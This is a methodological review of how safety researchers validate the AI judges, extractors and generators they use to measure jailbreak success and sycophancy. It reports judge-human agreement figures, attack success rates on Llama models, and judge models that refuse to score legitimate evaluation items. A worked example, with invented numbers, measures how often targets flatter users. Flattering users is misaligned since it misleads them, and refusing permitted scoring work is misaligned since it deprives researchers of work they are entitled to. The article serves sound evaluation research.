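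Several teams have tested the HarmBench classifier, and comparing their results can show how much the choice of replies matters. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) used HarmBench's own validation set, as Gao did. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues labelled 1,040 unfiltered replies to one kind of attack on two Llama models.

| Test of the HarmBench classifier | Replies in the test | Agreement with people |
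|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Unfiltered, 4.6% harmful | 97.4% |
| Gao | HarmBench validation set, 45% harmful | 90.1% |
| *HarmMetric Eval* | HarmBench validation set | 82.5% |
| *JailbreakBench* | Attack results and replies to harmless questions | 78.3% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, direct requests to two targets | Flagged by StrongREJECT, half harmful | 45% and 58% |

The highest score, 97.4% agreement with people, is the least impressive. The classifier missed 21 of the 48 replies that Wan and colleagues considered harmful, a recall of 56%. Its agreement was high because nearly all the other replies were easy to identify as harmless, and a judge that labeled every reply harmless would have scored 95.4%.

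The same problem affects the checks researchers include in their papers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge of simulated counselling sessions agreed with people on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.33 to 0.39. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) reports a higher kappa, 0.88, and 93.5% agreement, but half of the 200 replies answered harmless prompts, so the check is weaker evidence of agreement on difficult cases.

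*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included more replies on which judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched people on 78% of the replies that people could classify clearly, and Llama Guard on 77%. Both scores are well below 93.5% but far above a coin flip, as one would expect for a set with some contested replies.

The two 2026 audits contradict the earlier reports less than they seem to. Gao's figure for the HarmBench classifier is high, and the poor results come from contested replies in one audit and from small models not trained as judges in the other. The gap between Gao's 90.1% and *HarmMetric Eval*'s 82.5% is harder to explain, since both used the same set. It could come from differences in the prompt or in how they combined the human labels.

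### When the judge decides which model is safer

Errors on a few contested replies can change a study's conclusion. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies. The judges all agreed on 928 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, and disagreed on the remaining 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labeled harmful.

According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that was not significant. Under the HarmBench classifier's labels, the success rate was higher for Llama 2 (4.4%) than for Llama 3 (1.9%). Under the labels from OpenAI's moderation service, it was higher for Llama 3 (7.7%) than for Llama 2 (3.5%).

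The classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The moderation service flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies that people considered harmless. Nearly all of them were refusals, and most of the requests were about bombs or other weapons. A researcher who knew only each judge's overall accuracy couldn't have predicted either mistake.

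The choice of threshold had a similar effect. One GPT-4o judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Newer judges also disagree, and in *MultiBreak* (2026) the success rates from two recent safety judges differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

### Small judges and judges from the same company

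Small models used as judges can fail by giving almost everything the same label. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) had small models assess exam questions that larger models had written. Experts accepted 49% to 96% of the questions, depending on the prompt and the model that wrote them. Phi-4 mini never accepted more than 3%, while Mistral Small accepted 60% to 100%.

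Mistral Small sometimes scored well because it was lenient. For one prompt, it accepted every question GPT-4 wrote. Experts accepted 96% of those questions, so its F1 was 0.98, even though it also accepted all the ones they rejected. For small judge models, the share of items they accept can be as informative as their accuracy.

Jaldi and colleagues also saw signs that some judges favoured questions from their own model family. But favouritism is only one possible reason the small judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the questions.

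The safety study *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) checked for such favouritism directly. Its main judge, GPT-4o, came from the same company as one of the targets, GPT-4.1, so the researchers had a Claude model rejudge GPT-4.1's 125 replies to harmful requests. Claude rated 43.2% of them harmful, and the researchers concluded that leniency by GPT-4o didn't explain GPT-4.1's reported rate. This is reassuring for that result, but a check on one target can't rule out favouritism elsewhere.

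### Judges that refuse to score

A judge model can also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to score test answers. Claude refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was, and the software averaged the other four into a safety score without any warning. Comparisons between targets were still fair because the same two items were missing for every target.

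Refusals can be much more common. In a trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the prompt told the models they were acting as judges. The Coin Flip researchers left out proprietary models partly because of account suspensions.

*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, found that one judge refused to score a quarter of the items in a task while another refused none. If the software records a refusal as badly formatted output, researchers will look for the wrong problem. Rewording the instructions can also change which items a judge scores, so two versions of a prompt may seem to produce different verdicts only because the judge scored different items.

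### Disagreement among human labellers

Human labels contain errors too, but probably not enough to explain the worst results. The Coin Flip researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still score about 95%, far above the scores in the audit.

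Label errors could matter more in the audit's JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. When a person mislabels a reply, the judges that label it correctly are counted as wrong, so this set will include a disproportionate share of the human errors. If 5% of the human labels were wrong, the balanced set of 2,746 would contain about 137 errors. Even if all of them were among the 971, most of that set would still be failures by the judges.

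Many replies have no obvious correct label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two people labelled 240 replies and resolved their disagreements, but still classified 108 replies (45%) as ambiguous or partly compliant. That share is high because the researchers chose many disputed replies, but a study with only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would have forced each of those 108 into one of the two. By contrast, the three experts who labelled *JailbreakBench*'s replies agreed about 95% of the time.

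Labels also depend on the definition of harm. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, Wan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, they required that the text could plausibly cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a fake news request with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. Of the 76 papers on adversarial testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

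It also matters when researchers settle on a definition. Wan and colleagues fixed theirs after a trial run and before labelling the replies they reported. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) added a clause to its rule after the first labels were in. Under that clause, a reply counts as a refusal if it keeps the form of a harmful request but none of its content. The change may be sensible, but researchers who have already seen the judge's mistakes could choose a rule that makes the judge look better or worse.

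The first author alone assigned all of Wan and colleagues' labels, so the study can't show how often a second person would have disagreed. The paper notes that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would run, but may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is false. A labeller who can't tell may accept an invented claim as plausible.

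## How to validate a helper model and report its use

Large audits of judges tend to appear after many studies have already relied on those judges. A research team can run a much smaller audit of its own helpers before collecting results, and repeat parts of it during the study. The team needs to learn how often each helper fails on the study's own material and whether those failures could change the conclusion.

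In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) bases the validation a study needs on what it will claim. Researchers who use a model only as a tool have to show that it does its task well. If they make claims about a model's own tendencies, they also have to show that the test measures a stable tendency and not a reaction to wording. Both requirements usually apply to a safety study, because it uses the helper model as a tool to study the target model. For example, researchers who show that a judge model labels flattery accurately still have to test whether the target flatters users who phrase things differently.

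### Matching the test to the helper's job

Judging and extraction tasks have correct answers, so researchers can compare a helper model's output with human labels. Lin recommends adjusting the prompt on one set of labelled items (the development set), then testing the final version once on a second, held-out set. Testing on the development set would partly measure how well researchers had fitted the prompt to those items.

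A generator has no single correct output, so validating it means checking whether the material serves its purpose. In the Einstein study, an expert would check that each belief is false, and other readers would rate how strongly the student seems to hold it. This rating, which psychologists call a manipulation check, would reveal a generator that softens its messages. Lin doesn't require a generator to produce the same thing every time, because only the final material enters the study.

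A helper model that translates or rewrites messages has to change one thing and preserve everything else, and researchers should check both. For example, if the helper translates a student's message into German, a bilingual reader can confirm that the German is natural and that the student sounds as certain as in the original. A stronger test is to have a person translate 50 of the messages and check whether the target model flatters the user about as often with the human translations as with the helper's.

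These results apply only to the model the team tested. Lin cites a comparison on 11 text-classification tasks in which no model family led consistently and general benchmark rankings didn't reliably predict performance. A team that replaces its helper, even with a better model from the same company, has to repeat the test.

### Before the study

The team first writes down what counts as a correct output for each helper, including when it should return "none". Without a written rule, two careful people could label the same reply differently, and the team couldn't tell whether the helper had made a mistake or the task was unclear. For the Einstein study, the extractor's rule might be to copy every sentence in which the target states whether Einstein failed maths, and to return "none" if there isn't one. The rule also has to cover cases such as a reply that repeats the student's claim only to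 reject it.

The gold set should come from the study's own material, because a judge's accuracy can change with the subject and the target's writing style. The team divides the material by category and by target, then draws items at random within each group, since a simple random sample could easily contain only two or three replies from a small but important category. To validate a generator, the team instead makes trial requests in every category, because finished items can't show what the helper refuses to write.

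Two people then label the items without seeing the helper's output or the target's name. If they saw the helper's answer first, they might accept one they would not have chosen themselves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a set. Two or three experts judge a first batch together and write down their decision rules. They then label further batches separately, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and update the rules. Once their agreement has stayed high for two or three batches, one person can label the rest.

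One threshold for high agreement is 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when labellers always agree. Values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. A low value may mean that the labellers need training or that many of the replies are ambiguous. If the replies are ambiguous, the team should add a label for them instead of forcing agreement.

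The team should count each type of failure separately because they need different remedies. Suppose 100 trial calls to a generator return 82 usable messages, 9 refusals, 6 answers to the myth and 3 messages in which the student's belief is true. The 82% yield is useful for planning, but it doesn't separate the refusals, which leave the test set with fewer items, from the other failures, which contaminate it.

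The team also has to decide in advance how good the helper must be, because after seeing the results it will be tempted to accept whatever the helper achieved. It can set the threshold by working out how much the helper's errors would change the main result. In the earlier example, an extractor that invented claims in 10% of the replies that contained none added 5.4 percentage points to the failure rate. That error would stay below 1 point only if the extractor invented claims in at most 1.9% of those replies.

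*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use human ratings of generated text, used a model to answer a list of questions about each paper. The review refined its prompts on 26 papers, tested them on another 125, and reported the model's answers only for questions on which its accuracy was above 75%. Applying a threshold to each question is better than relying on an average, which could hide a question that the model nearly always gets wrong. But 75% is a low threshold for a safety result, and a model that got 94 of the 125 papers right on a question could have a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 82%.

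### How many items to check

A sample of n items gives an accuracy p̂, and the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true accuracy. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval works better than the simpler "plus or minus" formula when accuracy is close to 100%. If a helper gets 100 of 100 items right, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. The table shows how the Wilson interval narrows as the number of items grows, for a helper that gets 90% of them right.

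| Correct items | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

A team that requires 85% accuracy can't be confident that a helper meets that standard if it gets 90 of 100 items right, but 180 of 200 is just enough. Baltes and colleagues note that studies in related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying the number. That may be enough for one overall figure, but not for a breakdown. If the 100 items are spread evenly over five targets and two categories, each combination has only ten, and nine correct out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy of 60%.

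The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so reworded versions of one message count for less than separate messages.

As a rule of thumb, if the team checks n items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 60 items, that is about 5%. To show that the extractor invents claims in at most 1.9% of replies that contain no claims, the team would need to check about 160 such replies and find no invented claims. Replies that do contain claims don't count towards the 160, because this error can't occur in them.

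Random samples give particularly poor estimates of a judge's sensitivity when failures are rare. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, a judge that catches five of the six failures in the gold set could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%. The team therefore has to look for failures deliberately.

Researchers can label a larger share of the replies the judge flagged than of the rest. Suppose the invented judge from the earlier examples flags 670 of 10,000 replies, and people label 150 flagged replies and 150 unflagged ones. Each labelled reply then represents about 4.5 replies if it was flagged and about 62 if it was not. If people find 40 failures among the flagged replies and none among the unflagged ones, the estimated total is about 180 failures, or 1.8% of all replies. Finding just one failure among the unflagged replies would raise the estimate to about 240, or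 2.4%.

Sampling the replies that the judge flagged gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of missed failures. To find missed failures, the team needs clues that don't come from the judge, such as a second judge's disagreement or a category in which failures are more common. It can also plant human-written replies that clearly fail and count how many the judge catches. This provides as many failures as the team wants, but it overestimates the share the judge catches if the planted failures are more obvious than real ones. Whichever method it uses, the team has to record each item's chance of selection, or it can't weight the results afterwards.

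### During the study

A helper that passed its test can still fail later, on an unusual batch or after a company updates the model. The team should save every prompt exactly as sent, along with the raw output, time, model identifier and attempt number. Lin advises saving the output before any script processes it, so that others can check the script too. A spreadsheet of final labels can't show whether an empty cell was a correct "none", a refusal or a crash.

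Scripts can then search for visible failures. They can detect refusals by their typical phrases, but phrase lists miss some, so someone should also read a sample of the empty and very short outputs. A large difference in length between a message and its translation suggests that the helper answered the message or added notes. The team can use correct translations from the development set to decide how large a difference to flag. For extractions, the script checks that the returned words appear in the right part of the source.

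None of these checks detects a plausible error, so people also have to read some outputs that look fine. Reading every 50th output in a run of 2,000 gives a sample of 40. If those 40 contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the sample would probably reveal a helper that had started to fail often.

The team should set a limit on retries beforehand. If a generator refuses 60% of severe scenarios on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, three attempts leave about 22% of them missing. But the versions it eventually writes may be milder than those it refused. The team should mark items that came from a retry and compare their severity with that of the others.

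Repeating part of the work with a second helper can reveal errors that depend on the choice of model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends giving several models the same task and having people review a sample. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) used three models from different companies to select papers for a review. The best single model found 95% of the relevant papers. Accepting a paper if any of the three accepted it raised this to 98%, but about a third of the accepted papers were irrelevant. This trade-off was sensible because people read every accepted paper and could remove the irrelevant ones, but would not have noticed a missed paper.

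The 98% figure is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with 57 of 58 relevant papers, which gives an interval of 91% to almost 100%. Korn and colleagues also seem to have chosen their prompt using the same papers, which may have raised the figure slightly.

People should check the cases where two helper models disagree. However, Baltes and colleagues warn that two models may agree only because they share a bias.

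### After the study

The team should report the main result both uncorrected and corrected with the formulas described earlier for wrong labels and missing items. Gao recommends reporting the raw and corrected attack success rates alongside the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled replies from the same data. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the correction. If only one version supports the conclusion, the study hasn't settled the question.

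If a helper misses the threshold, the team can have people do that part of the work, drop the question, or change the prompt or the model. A changed helper needs new test items because the team has learned from the old ones, which are now part of the development set.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, makes it harder to adjust the threshold later. Prompt development is hard to plan in detail, so Lin suggests that researchers first register how they will develop and validate the instrument, then add the plan for the main experiment once the instrument works.

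### What the guidelines require

Several groups published reporting guidelines for research with language models in 2025 and 2026. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present *GUIDE-LLM*, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social science, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). They asked 68 experts to rate a draft and then 80 experts to vote on the revision. They kept the items that more than two thirds supported and made several of the others optional. Baltes and colleagues' guidelines come from 22 software engineering researchers and separate what a study "must" report from what it "should" report. The table compares these two sets of guidelines with Lin's workflow.

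| | *GUIDE-LLM* | Baltes and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Standard item | Must | Minimum |
| Prompts | Exact text, or a redacted example | Must, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality | Exact text |
| Human check of outputs | Standard item | Should, if no benchmark fits | Depends on the helper's role |
| Raw outputs or logs | Asks whether they are shared | Should | Minimum |
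| Comparison with another model | Optional | Should, with an open model | Part of the robustness checks |

The three agree on versions and prompts but differ more on how to show that the results don't depend on one model. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for political and social scientists, adds a summary of the other models, prompts and settings the researchers tried. This summary is valuable because a team that tried 20 prompts and reports only the best one will probably overstate how well its helper works.

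TRIPOD-LLM, a longer checklist for healthcare research, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, according to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025). But a long checklist may still miss the failures that matter most in safety research.

The clearest gap in *GUIDE-LLM* is that it never mentions refusals. Its item on post-processing covers empty and malformed outputs and any data the researchers excluded, but a team could truthfully report that it removed 68 unusable outputs without saying that 60 of them were severe scenarios. The checklist makes reporting the number of calls optional and treats it as a measure of cost, although readers also need it to calculate the yield. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, comes closer to covering refusals. It requires researchers to describe the input, the task, the form of the output and any later processing, and warns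 that leaving these out hides how often the model failed to comply.

Baltes and colleagues also exclude translation, which they group with proofreading as a peripheral use. That makes sense when a researcher translates a finished paper, but in a multilingual safety study the helper model's translations are the test items. *GUIDE-LLM* does list translation as a use to report.

*GUIDE-LLM* also has no item on how helper errors affect the main result. A team could complete every item and report that its judge agrees with people 90% of the time without saying whether the other 10% of judgments affect that result.

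Even so, a completed checklist can show readers details they might otherwise miss. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes a completed *GUIDE-LLM* checklist for an experiment on model-written explanations. According to the checklist, GPT-4o wrote the explanations for a validation study with 63 people, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those for the main study with 128. By Lin's rule, the validation study's results don't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The checklist also records that two people compared the explanations with expert-written ones before use, which is better evidence for the explanations GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

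### How often papers report these details

Reviews of published papers suggest that many omit basic details. Korn and colleagues examined 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences. About 92% named the model, but only 16% gave the exact version. About 70% printed at least some prompts word for word, and 23% mentioned prompt wording as a threat to the validity of their results.

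Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, looked for nine common problems in 72 papers on security and language models, including papers on AI safety. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. In 53 papers, readers couldn't identify the exact model, and none of those papers acknowledged this problem. Labels from a model that nobody had validated were present throughout 8 papers, in parts of 6 more and probably in another one. Nine of those 15 papers discussed the issue, a higher share than for any other problem.

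Social scientists also seem to worry more about a model's accuracy than about its effect on their conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using models to label text. Many recommended the practice without rigorous validation, and only about four mentioned that wrong labels could change a study's statistical conclusions.

Most papers in these reviews predate the guidelines, so the figures describe researchers' habits, not how they responded to the guidelines. None of the reviews measured how often papers report helper refusals.

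### A completed report for the flattery study

The tables below fill these gaps for an English-only version of the Einstein study. All the models and numbers are invented. The researchers plan 500 messages, 400 with harmless myths and 100 with health myths, and send each usable message to two targets. A study with translated messages would need another column for the translator.

| | Generator | Extractor | Judge |
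|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model G, March snapshot | Model E, 8 billion parameters, 8-bit file with checksum | Model J, January snapshot |
| Dates of use | 9–10 March | 16 March | 17–18 March |
| Settings | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 |
| Prompts | Published, with two abandoned versions | Published | Published |
| Calls made | 534 | 928 | 923 |
| Refusals on first attempt | Harmless myths: 4 of 400; health myths: 30 of 100 | None | None |
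| Retries | 34, one for each refusal; 10 succeeded | 8 for unreadable JSON; all succeeded | 3 for invalid labels; all succeeded |
| Exclusions | 16 faulty messages (10 harmless, 6 health) | None; people corrected 11 extractions whose words weren't in the reply | None |
| Human checks | All 476 messages | 300 replies, two labellers | The same 300 replies |
| Error rates | 9 answers and 7 true beliefs among 476 messages | Invented a claim in 4 of 120 replies without one; missed 9 of 180 claims | For each target, the whole chain caught 27 of 30 failures and wrongly flagged 6 of 120 acceptable replies |

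The generator produced 460 usable messages from 534 calls, a yield of 86%. The study kept 97% of the planned messages about harmless myths but only 72% of those about health. The error rates in the judge's column combine errors by the extractor and the judge, because the labellers read the target's original replies.

The final entry is the effect on the main result, the share of replies in which the target flatters the user.

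| | As the judge measured it | After correcting the labels | Also reweighted to the planned mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 19.8% | 17.4% | 18.0% |
| Target B | 16.7% | 13.8% | 14.9% |

The last step assumes that the missing messages resemble the others in their category. Target A remains about 3 points worse throughout, so helper errors don't seem to explain the gap. But the final rates have margins of error of about 6 points, and the gap between them has a margin of almost 9, so the results don't show which target flatters users more. Using only the raw labels would have given the gap a margin of 5 points, which is still too wide to separate the targets and overstates the comparison's precision.

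### Cost, changing models and dangerous prompts

Human checks use up some of the time that helpers save. If two people each spend two minutes on a reply, labelling 300 replies takes 20 hours. Labelling 10,000 would take about 670, so in a large study the check takes only a small part of the time the helper saves. The size of the gold set depends mostly on the number of targets and categories, so it hardly grows when the team collects more replies for each.

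The objection is stronger in a small study. Two people could label all 920 replies in the flattery study in about 61 hours, which would reduce the margin of error for target A from about 6 points to 3.5. If the team can spare the extra 41 hours, it would do better without the judge. Once the two people agree consistently, having only one of them label most of the replies would save time.

A second objection is that validation soon goes out of date, because companies update and withdraw their models. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate speech detection that had identified its model only as GPT-4. One GPT-4 snapshot found 82% of the hateful posts, and another found 41%. Baltes and colleagues add that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Some companies provide identifiers that can show that a hosted model has changed, but these don't restore access to the old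 version.

This makes exact repetition unlikely and record-keeping more important. If the team saves the raw outputs, others can relabel them after the model is no longer available. The team can also run the same 50 gold items at the start and end of the study to look for large changes. If the team repeats part of the work with an open-weight model and records the exact file, later researchers can run that part themselves. The exact file matters because smaller versions of a model, which store each weight with fewer bits, can behave differently even when they share a name. In one of Evertz and colleagues' tests, attempts to extract a secret that CodeLlama 7B had been told to keep succeeded 15% of the time with the 4-bit version from one source and 58% of the time with the 4-bit version from another.

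The third objection, which is specific to safety research, is that publishing every prompt could give attackers a collection of working prompts, even though it helps other researchers check the study. Baltes and colleagues allow exceptions for privacy and confidentiality, and *GUIDE-LLM* allows redacted examples for privacy or length. Neither set of guidelines has a rule for material that is dangerous in itself.

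Partial release can meet much of the need for disclosure. Baltes and colleagues say that researchers must fully disclose their instruments, even when they can't disclose what they studied. In a safety study, the instructions for the judge and the extractor are instruments, and they usually contain nothing an attacker could use. The team can publish those in full, together with the categories, the number of items in each, the refusal counts, the error rates and some harmless examples. It can share the harmful items only with researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. If the team also publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the withheld file, those researchers can confirm that they received the file used in the study. The team needs to decide separately whether to publish the generator's instructions, since they may be enough to recreate the withheld items.

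Gao took a similar approach by releasing scripts that download the existing benchmark when run, so the project doesn't redistribute the harmful text. Gao also released only the totals from a human audit, not the label for each item, so others can't re-examine individual decisions. Releasing each label with its item number would probably have allowed that without revealing any harmful text.
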